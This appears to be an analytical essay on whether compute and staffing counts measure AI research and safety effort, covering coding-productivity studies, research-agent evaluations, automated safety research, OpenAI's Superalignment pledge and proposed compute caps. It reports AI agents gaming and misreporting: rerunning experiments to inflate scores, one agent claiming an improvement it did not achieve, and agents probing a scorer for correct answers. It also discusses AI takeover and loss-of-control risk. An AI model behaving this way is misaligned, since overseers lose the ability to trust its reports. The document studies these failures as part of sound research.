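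The most productive people may get new tools first, which makes the tools look more effective than they are. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found this at a mid-sized software company. Developers who adopted AI early already had output nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers before they started using it. Simply comparing users with non-users would have attributed this existing gap to AI. An AI company that gives its best researchers the most chips could similarly overestimate how much the chips contribute to results.

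### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging means accepting it. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

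To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though they argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience.

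Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Even if AI caused the whole increase in pull requests, each 1% of extra spending came with only about 0.18% more of them. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the $42 excludes spending on Cursor, an older tool that many developers were still using.

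The evidence suggests that these developers didn't split their work into smaller pieces, even though a public target tempts people to do so. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues caution that none of these figures measures the value of the added code.

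The company's code review also changed. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%, while the share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But a merged pull request was weaker evidence of human approval in 2026 than in 2024, which a count of pull requests would not show.

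Gains also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by an estimated 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. AI companies might see a similar difference between a new line of research and a large, old system that few people understand.

### From code to finished software

Pull requests are still an early stage in making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, through to the release of new versions. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

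| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from seventeen times as much code to 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which makes the two strong complements. In a simple production function with this elasticity and equal weights on code and human effort, doubling the code would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

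They also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since both found that pull requests roughly doubled or rose somewhat more. He and colleagues might also have found a smaller gain if they had been able to follow the work further. This is a reason to discount AI companies' figures, such as Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. But research differs from commercial software, because code that is never released can still be useful. A researcher may run it once, learn something and throw it away. Research also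 has its own human stages, such as deciding which result to believe, and neither study measured how much of the gain remains after those stages.

### Research agents on fixed budgets

A more direct test is to give agents a research problem and a budget. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with SDPO, a method humans recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

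Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, or 35% by a more generous assessment, but its method also made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the write-up reported one. The two projects would look equal if measured by research compute, each costing $4,500 to $9,000 at the GPU prices that Denain and Wu assumed.

Some of that compute did not go to useful research. When the models got stuck, both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning included statements that this would inflate the results. A company would record those GPU-hours as experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all such work carefully, which uses up some of the labour agents are supposed to save.

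The training data of two newer models probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method from memory, but it fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Both finding a new idea and implementing a known one were therefore difficult.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on less clearly defined problems. It used the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write its own paper. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

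The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. They had repeatedly asked other AI systems for criticism, and those systems caught many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

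Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. An inference budget therefore measures how much effort a company allows, which can be far more than its agents use. A larger budget would not have helped these two agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), another evaluation of agents that write papers, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

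Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Companies have since released better models. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a newer test by Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The test gives agents 45 research tasks, with at most 12 hours on an H100 GPU for each. An agent's score is the percentage it closes of the gap between a working baseline and the best theoretically possible result. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of 13 models, at 29.7%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month earlier, scored 24.9%.

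The newer model did about a fifth better with the same compute limits, an improvement that a count of GPU-hours would not show. The type of task mattered even more, since no model averaged above 6.2% on pretraining. The theoretical best may be unattainable, so these percentages don't show how agents compare with people.

### Automated safety researchers

Agents have done much better on safety problems with a clear score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the best-known case, Anthropic's 800-hour experiment. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

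They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

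In one version of the experiment, the researchers assigned each of the nine agents a different starting research direction. In another, also with nine agents, the agents chose their own directions and soon converged on a few similar ideas. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score.

The results carried over only partly to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance improved by half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, so a better attempt might succeed.

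The score of 0.97 may also be somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out which answers were correct. The 800 hours of agent work produced a near-perfect score on small models but, so far, no measurable gain in a production system.

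Anthropic's follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), took more precautions. Teams of five agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate model checked their code for cheating before each training run. Every method got the same budget of about half an hour on one H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. A team stopped after 48 hours or when it no longer made progress.

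The table shows how many methods each team tried and how far its best method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The score is a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method that fails completely on one benchmark scores zero overall.

| Type of misbehaviour | Methods tried | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed goal) | 44 | 96% |
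| Prompt injection (obeying hidden instructions) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes) | 221 | 26% |

Teams that tried more methods generally achieved less, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. This is probably because teams kept going on hard problems and stopped early on easy ones; the extra attempts surely didn't make the results worse. People do the same, so a large safety budget may mean either that a company is making progress or that it has a problem it can't solve.

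The methods generalized better than those from the first experiment. All ten improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. In a trial closer to production, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released after its full safety training closed 72%.

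Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the researchers worked on. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If every method were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the best of 150 would still score about eight points above average.

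The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent used about $4 of inference an hour while a researcher earned $150. A 48-hour search by five agents would cost at most $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, although chips and monitoring cost extra. Such a search would barely raise safety's measured share of spending, even if it solved the problem.

All of this applies to problems that someone already knows how to measure. The web version of the study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers suggest this warning is justified. Ten times as many agents might greatly speed up work on known failures but do little to find unknown ones.

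### Safety scores that rise with capability

A measurable safety result may have little to do with safety research. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with both general capability and training compute. The title refers to the risk that companies will present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

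A model that knows more facts will usually make fewer false statements, so its score on a test of truthfulness can rise even if nobody has worked on making it honest. Suppose a safety score rises ten points from one model to the next, with eight points due to greater capability and only two due to the company's safety research. If the company had closed its safety team, the score would still have risen eight points, and the new model would still have looked safer to the public.

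The same overlap affects how to count spending. If the easiest way to raise a safety score is to make the model more capable, a team trying to raise the score may end up doing capabilities research. The study proposes defining safety research as work on goals that can be separated in the data from general improvements. Under this definition, some mixed-purpose work in a company's budget would no longer count as safety spending.

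However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it may appear. Companies with more compute probably also put more effort into safety training, so safety scores and capability could rise together even if the safety work was essential. When a more capable model does make fewer dangerous mistakes, its users are safer whatever the cause. The study gives good reason to question whether safety work caused the improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvement isn't real.

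It also covers models from 2024 or earlier. Chen and colleagues' later experiment is a useful test because it fixed each model's size, limited training to half an hour and barred the agents from copying a stronger model's answers. Capability could hardly have changed much under those conditions, but the best method still closed 82% of the gap on deception. Safety work can therefore greatly improve some safety scores without extra scale.

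Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model less capable but not methods that made it more capable, so a small part of the gains could still come from capability. Their capability tests also covered only mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. When agents worked towards a single benchmark instead of several, the agents' methods failed to carry over to other benchmarks. This suggests that a safety score can also mislead when a team learns to pass one test without making the model safer in general.

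### Where compute predicts results well

Compute has been a very good predictor in one part of AI development, the training of a single model. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and for a given training method it follows a simple curve:

loss = a × compute^(−b) + c

Here *c* is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the rest of the loss by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used a curve of this kind to predict the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. The prediction was accurate, which is one reason companies risk huge sums on a single run.

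The relationship also holds roughly across models from different developers, although it is less precise because their methods differ. *Safetywashing* indirectly supports this by showing that scores rose with training compute even on benchmarks designed to measure safety. Chips are the first thing to check when predicting which companies could build the most capable models in a year's time.

But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and the results of the rest depend much more on which ideas people choose to test. The 3,000 GPU-hours that Sol and Fable 5 each used belong to the rest. The best evidence that compute predicts results therefore covers only a small part of a company's R&D compute.

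Research also needs some minimum of people and chips, so input counts are most informative near zero. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the longest search used about 110 GPU-hours for training, which would cost a few hundred dollars. A safety team with no GPUs could not have tested any method. For a team that already has 100,000 GPU-hours, another 110 would make little difference unless it had a good idea to test.

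### Uses for an input count

Outsiders can infer from a very low count of safety researchers that a company is neglecting safety work, but they can't infer from a high count that it isn't. Two or three researchers can't study deception, monitor the company's agents and test every new model thoroughly, however talented they are. Automation weakens the inference from a low count, because a small team could direct many agents. But someone still has to choose the problems and check the results, so a company with few safety staff and little safety compute is almost certainly neglecting the work.

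Counts can also help managers inside a company plan. A manager can expect more compute to speed up a team's work when its experiments are waiting for chips, or more people to do so when results are piling up unchecked. In both cases the manager needs to know what is holding the team back as well as how many resources it has.

Comparisons over time are reasonable when the work, tools and counting rule stay much the same. With AI, that may be true for only a few months. The software company's spending on its main AI tool rose twentyfold in the nine months from July 2025, while the number of pull requests per dollar fell by more than 90%. Applying the July ratio to the following April's spending would have overestimated the number of pull requests more than tenfold.

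Input counts are least useful for judging whether safety is keeping up with capabilities, because the experiments with agents show that productivity can differ greatly even between safety problems. A 10% safety share might be plenty if the main dangers resemble reward hacking in Chen and colleagues' tests, but far too little if they resemble sycophancy or have no benchmark.

A company could make its counts more useful by also reporting, for each year, how many safety methods its researchers tried on a production model, how many worked on tests the researchers had not seen, and how many it put into use. In such a report, Anthropic's first experiment would appear as 800 agent-hours, one production trial and no successful method. If safety compute kept doubling for several years while the number of successful methods stayed the same, the company's board would have reason to ask whether the problems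 had become harder or the money was going to the wrong projects.

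## Minimum safety shares as pledges and rules

A safety share can describe what a company does, or it can be a target that the company promises to meet or a government imposes. Setting a target can make the measure less reliable, because the company gains by reaching the number whether or not it does more safety research. OpenAI set itself the best-known target in 2023, and within a year people disagreed about what it had promised and whether it had kept that promise.

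### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received that share. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told him that it received far less, through the ordinary compute budget that OpenAI revised every quarter. When the team asked for more chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused.

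One of these people said that nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team would have been entitled to these numbers:

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Total chip-years |
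|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 1% in its first year and still been on schedule, so nobody could have proved a breach until the fourth year.

The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the company's size in 2023. If the pledge applied to the roughly 0.2 gigawatts of capacity OpenAI had at the end of that year, a fifth of that capacity would have been about 2% of the company's compute two years later. The true figure may be higher, because "secured" could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

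The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. Kahn relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". One source said the shortage had existed from the start, and most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence in the company.

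In a letter later that year, OpenAI replied that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team, and that it was still upholding it. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI introduced the team and the compute together as a response to the dangers of superintelligence. The broader reading would also make the target much easier to meet, since the company could count routine tests of new products. Without a published breakdown of OpenAI's compute, outsiders can't check whether it met the target under either reading.

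### A third of budgets or a quarter of compute

Also in 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued that at least one-third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes in a short history of such commitments. A budget covers salaries as well as chips, and the amount a one-third share requires grows with the company. "Ethical use" also includes work, such as fairness research, that a narrow count of safety research leaves out.

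The invented company with 1,000 researchers spends $11 billion a year on R&D, including $750 million on safety. A third of its R&D spending would be almost $3.7 billion, nearly five times what it spends on safety now. If the company kept its 150 safety researchers, each would have about $23 million of compute a year, compared with $4 million now and $11 million for a capabilities researcher. To keep the current ratio of compute to safety researchers, it would need more than 700 of them. It could reach that number over several years, but a rule that took effect at once would probably lead to many needlessly large experiments.

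In a more recent proposal, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026) wants companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd's reading of two industry sources puts the low-end estimate for safety at 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The comparison has several weaknesses. Much of a nuclear builder's safety spending goes to known protections, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The nearest equivalents at an AI company are monitors, misuse classifiers and security, which a count of safety research would exclude. Regulators also specify what a reactor must withstand, and the cost of safety follows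 from that standard. A reactor without adequate cooling would fail inspection even if its builder had spent half the budget on safety.

The nuclear figures suggest that an industry can spend a quarter of its capital on safety and still operate. They don't show that spending a quarter would make AI safe, and ptd concedes that it would not be enough. The argument for this minimum is that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

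The trigger of 205 comes from comparing the worst AI attack so far with the Chernobyl accident, which did about $700 billion of damage. ptd puts the damage from the AI attack, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169 on the index. If danger doubles with every five points, as ptd assumes, the 36 points from 169 to 205 multiply it by about 147. A comparable attack at 205 would then do $440 billion to $880 billion of damage, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

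This result is very sensitive to the assumed rate, which ptd calls heavily simplified. If danger rose by only 50% with every five points, damage on Chernobyl's scale would come only at a score of about 231, well above the 210 at which the AI Futures Project's model places AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.

The proposal would also need to specify what the 25% is a share of. For Anthropic, a quarter of R&D compute would be about four times the 6% it reported for safety in one week in July, while a quarter of all compute would be six to eleven times safety's estimated share of that total.

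### Five steps to an audited figure

OpenAI's pledge had no agreed method of calculation and no outside check. Dean and Larsen have designed a procedure that would supply both.

A company would first log every job on its chips, labeling each as research, customer use, internal use of models, or monitoring. Each monitoring job would be linked to the work it monitors. The log would also include conversation transcripts, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep them. In those cases, an auditor couldn't use the transcripts to confirm that a real customer was using the model for its own purposes.

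Next, the company would classify the jobs and add up their hours, giving faster chips more weight. In an illustrative log by Dean and Larsen, one research job uses 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. A GB200 has about two and a half times the theoretical speed of an H100, so the job counts as 240,000 H100-hours. Without this conversion, a company could make its safety share look larger by giving safety teams its old chips. If safety used 10,000 hours on H100s and capabilities used 90,000 on GB200s, safety would have 10% of the hours but about 4% of the computing power.

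The third step is to estimate idle compute, because a company could hide research there. If a company reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities, and used another 7% for capabilities but reported it as idle, its capabilities compute would be 35% larger than it admitted.

The company would then publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip conversion rates, an estimate of its error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires of leading developers, then moving to financial disclosures or a law with serious penalties. Executives could still lie, and employees could deceive their managers, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a strong reason to check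 them.

Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland divides this task into confirming that the visible chips do what the company claims and that there are no others. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a real slowdown, because a company under a limit would have much more reason to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under a limit. If that means six percentage points of all compute, an audit could easily distinguish 66% from 20%, but it could not reliably distinguish a company that gives safety 5% of its compute from one that gives it nothing.

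### From 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen would use these disclosures to move compute away from capabilities research. Their two example allocations show the same company before and after such a change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customers whose conversations the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
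| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities allocation, which falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 points freed, 32 go to customers, seven to classifiers and seven to research. Most of the freed compute therefore earns money, which makes the change easier for a company to afford. The classifiers' share grows mainly because there is more customer use to check.

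Safety's share of R&D compute rises much faster than the amount of compute it receives. If all the other research is safety research, its share goes from 5.9% to 37%, which would meet Bengio's one-third if that applied to compute rather than money. But cutting capabilities research to 19% would have raised the share to 17% even if safety had received no more compute.

How much this would slow capabilities research depends on whether people or agents do the work. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress would continue at about 58% of its former speed if people supplied the labour. If agents did all the work and lost compute in the same proportion, the speed could fall to 30%.

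Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. Lifland similarly argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

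A percentage cap also allows more capabilities research as a company grows. If a company's total compute doubles every six months and it cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of the total, that research will be back to its original amount of compute in about ten months. A cap on the absolute amount of compute would avoid this, but it would affect companies of different sizes very differently.

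### A cap or a minimum

A safety minimum alone need not slow capabilities research. In the first allocation, a company could raise other research from 4% to 25% of compute by taking all 21 percentage points used to serve customers, without cutting capabilities research. No company would turn away all its customers, but it could take some of the compute that serves them and rent the rest of what it needs. Dean and Larsen argue that slowing AI requires reducing some input to AI development or making companies use their inputs less efficiently, and a safety minimum does neither by itself.

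Lifland gives another reason to limit research compute as well as large training runs. Improvements that accumulate while a training run is delayed could cause a sudden jump in capability once the run starts, and someone could steal them in the meantime.

A cap also makes it less important how mixed-purpose work is classified. Under Dean and Larsen's strict definition, mixed-purpose projects fall under the cap. They admit that many cases are hard to decide, but think the exact line isn't important as long as a company can't get large capabilities gains from compute outside the cap.

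This rule has a drawback for safety. A team whose method makes models both more honest and more useful would have to compete with capabilities teams for the 20%, unlike a team whose method has no commercial value. Companies might then neglect the safety methods they would be most willing to adopt. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose that accounting standards should limit gaming without discouraging responsible work to lower risk. Under this rule, those two aims conflict.

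An earlier plan from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, combined two minimums. Companies would use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety, which would cap capabilities at 5%.

Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything done on the 25% of compute set aside for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its own models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors could enforce the 25% without deciding whether each project was about safety.

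Publication would make the research less realistic, though, because safety researchers often need to study the company's most advanced models and methods, and a company won't use those in experiments if it has to publish them. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. The auditors would make sure that any capabilities progress was still published. The group still expects some of the safety research to help capabilities, and in its forecasts it assumes that the 25% helps them as much as another 5% of compute would.

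It recommends starting with a minimum of about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if all of it ended up advancing capabilities, and raising the minimum once the rules work. Even 5% would probably be more than the share of Anthropic's total compute now used for safety, under a strict count.

The group also sees a drawback in any constant percentage, because most of the extra time comes early, while AI is still relatively weak. Time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could help more with safety. A waiting period that makes companies do their research with older models adds most of its time later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, it favours using both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period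 has more effect in the long run.

### Who should give up compute for safety

Dean and Larsen would take compute from capabilities research and give most of it to customers. Gan uses an economic model to ask whether customers should instead give up some of their compute. The model covers a single developer during a takeoff, the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

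Some of the risk in the model comes from each month spent with a dangerous system and some from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use, and the other half has diminishing returns:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

At a 5% share of compute, the rate is 1. Doubling the share to 10% raises the rate by about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% raises the rate by 36%.

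Taking extra safety compute from customers reduces the services they receive during the takeoff. If the compute comes from capabilities research instead, customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities research would release at the end of the takeoff. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also adds months of exposure at each level of capability. On balance, in the baseline, a unit of safety compute from capabilities research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit from customers.

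Whether this advantage justifies the delay depends on how much compute customers could use after the takeoff. If they could use more than 63.5% of the total, taking safety compute from customers is cheaper. Below that level, capabilities research should give some up too. The table shows the reduction in cumulative risk for each unit of customer services lost:

| After the takeoff | Compute taken from customers | Compute taken from capabilities research |
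|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed compute | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the model's main comparison, customers lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Within this limit, moving compute from customers to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

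The best policy also gives safety more of its extra compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining risk. A schedule that puts most of the compute in the fourth year, as in the last reading of OpenAI's pledge, would do the reverse. But the baseline assumes that lessons from weaker models remain just as useful for stronger ones. If they don't, the case for using the compute early is weaker.

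The better source of compute for safety could be different for a real company. In the model, it is better to take compute from capabilities research than from customers if that research uses more than about 64% of the total. Gan places Anthropic above this level because at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But if capabilities research accounts for only half of that 73%, its share is about 37%, and customers may be the better source.

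### What the fall from 75% to 51% rests on

Gan presents these results as conditional on a scenario, not as estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. The 75% risk comes from AI Futures Project writers, who gave it "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain. They suggested that strict safety assessments might lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff and sets the productivity of safety research to match.

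This makes safety research very productive. A year of it at the ordinary rate cuts all later risk by almost two-thirds. By the end of an 18-month takeoff, raising safety's share to 14.8% would cut the monthly risk by another 43%. If each month of safety work taught researchers half as much, the extra reduction would be only 24%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety work actually teaches researchers, and the evidence on whether more inputs bring results, especially in safety research, is too mixed to base an estimate on.

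The assumed link between compute and capabilities is less extreme. Halving capabilities research lengthens the takeoff by only 4.1 months, partly because the developer keeps getting more chips. Gan's equations give a delay of about nine months for Dean and Larsen's stricter cap, which is a cut from 66% to 15%. That is fairly close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year, though the two calculations start at different points in AI's development.

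The two proposals treat customers so differently because of a disagreement about delay. Gan treats delay as bad for customers and limits it to 12 months because a rival might catch up. Dean and Larsen want delay because it gives governments time to act. Someone who shares their view would not choose a plan that keeps every capabilities advance on its original date, even if the plan lowered the risk within the model.

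Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split, and that the developer has no aims of its own. The model can therefore show what a minimum safety share might achieve if everyone complied, but not how a company would respond to one. The results suggest that a fixed share does nearly as well as a flexible one unless safety work also advances capabilities, which could be true of a good deal of real safety research.

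### Relabelling and waste

A rule on compute has a strong advantage over a rule on safety itself because auditors can start checking it soon. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Judging whether a model is safe enough requires opinions about future risk, and companies would press the assessors to be lenient. A limit on compute also applies to every company in the same way, so a government would find it harder to use against a company it disliked.

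But it is easier to verify that a job is training than that it is safety research. A company could relabel capabilities work by describing an experiment in terms of its safety benefits, or by splitting a project so that the part with an obvious effect on capabilities looks small. It could also have an outside firm generate training data and count none of that compute as its own. Dean and Larsen warn that outside compute and misclassification can distort the figures even if nobody lies. A manager who needs two more percentage points of safety compute will tend to classify a borderline project as safety.

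Suppose 6% of a company's R&D compute goes purely to safety and 10% to mixed-purpose work, and a new rule requires 25% for safety. The company has to move 19 percentage points to safety under a strict definition, but only nine under a generous one that counts the mixed-purpose work. A cap on capabilities would give the company just as strong a reason to relabel work, but in that case, under the strict definition, it would be up to the company to show that a project has no effect on capabilities.

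A minimum can also lead a company to waste compute, because it has to use the compute for safety even when its researchers have no good experiments to run. They could repeat old experiments, train larger models than a question requires or let chips run inefficiently, and an auditor would still see genuine safety projects using the required number of GPU-hours. A cap mostly avoids this problem because the company can sell any compute it isn't allowed to use for capabilities.

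Politicians have little agreed text to work from. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI means in practice, and fears that governments will rush to adopt a flawed version. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases his outline for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He does not list a minimum safety share among them. The think tank IFP would wait until automated research passes a risk threshold and then encourage companies to move compute and staff to safer uses, which could be safety research or new products.

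If lawmakers want a minimum, they could guarantee safety researchers access to compute without requiring them to use it. A company might reserve 15% of its R&D compute for safety, let the head of safety approve projects, and release any unused compute to customers but not to capabilities research. It would also publish how much compute its safety teams requested, received and used. Making use optional would remove the pressure to run pointless experiments, and publishing the figures would have shown that OpenAI refused requests from its Superalignment team. A weak head of safety could still ask for too little, so an auditor would need to talk to the researchers as well as read the logs.
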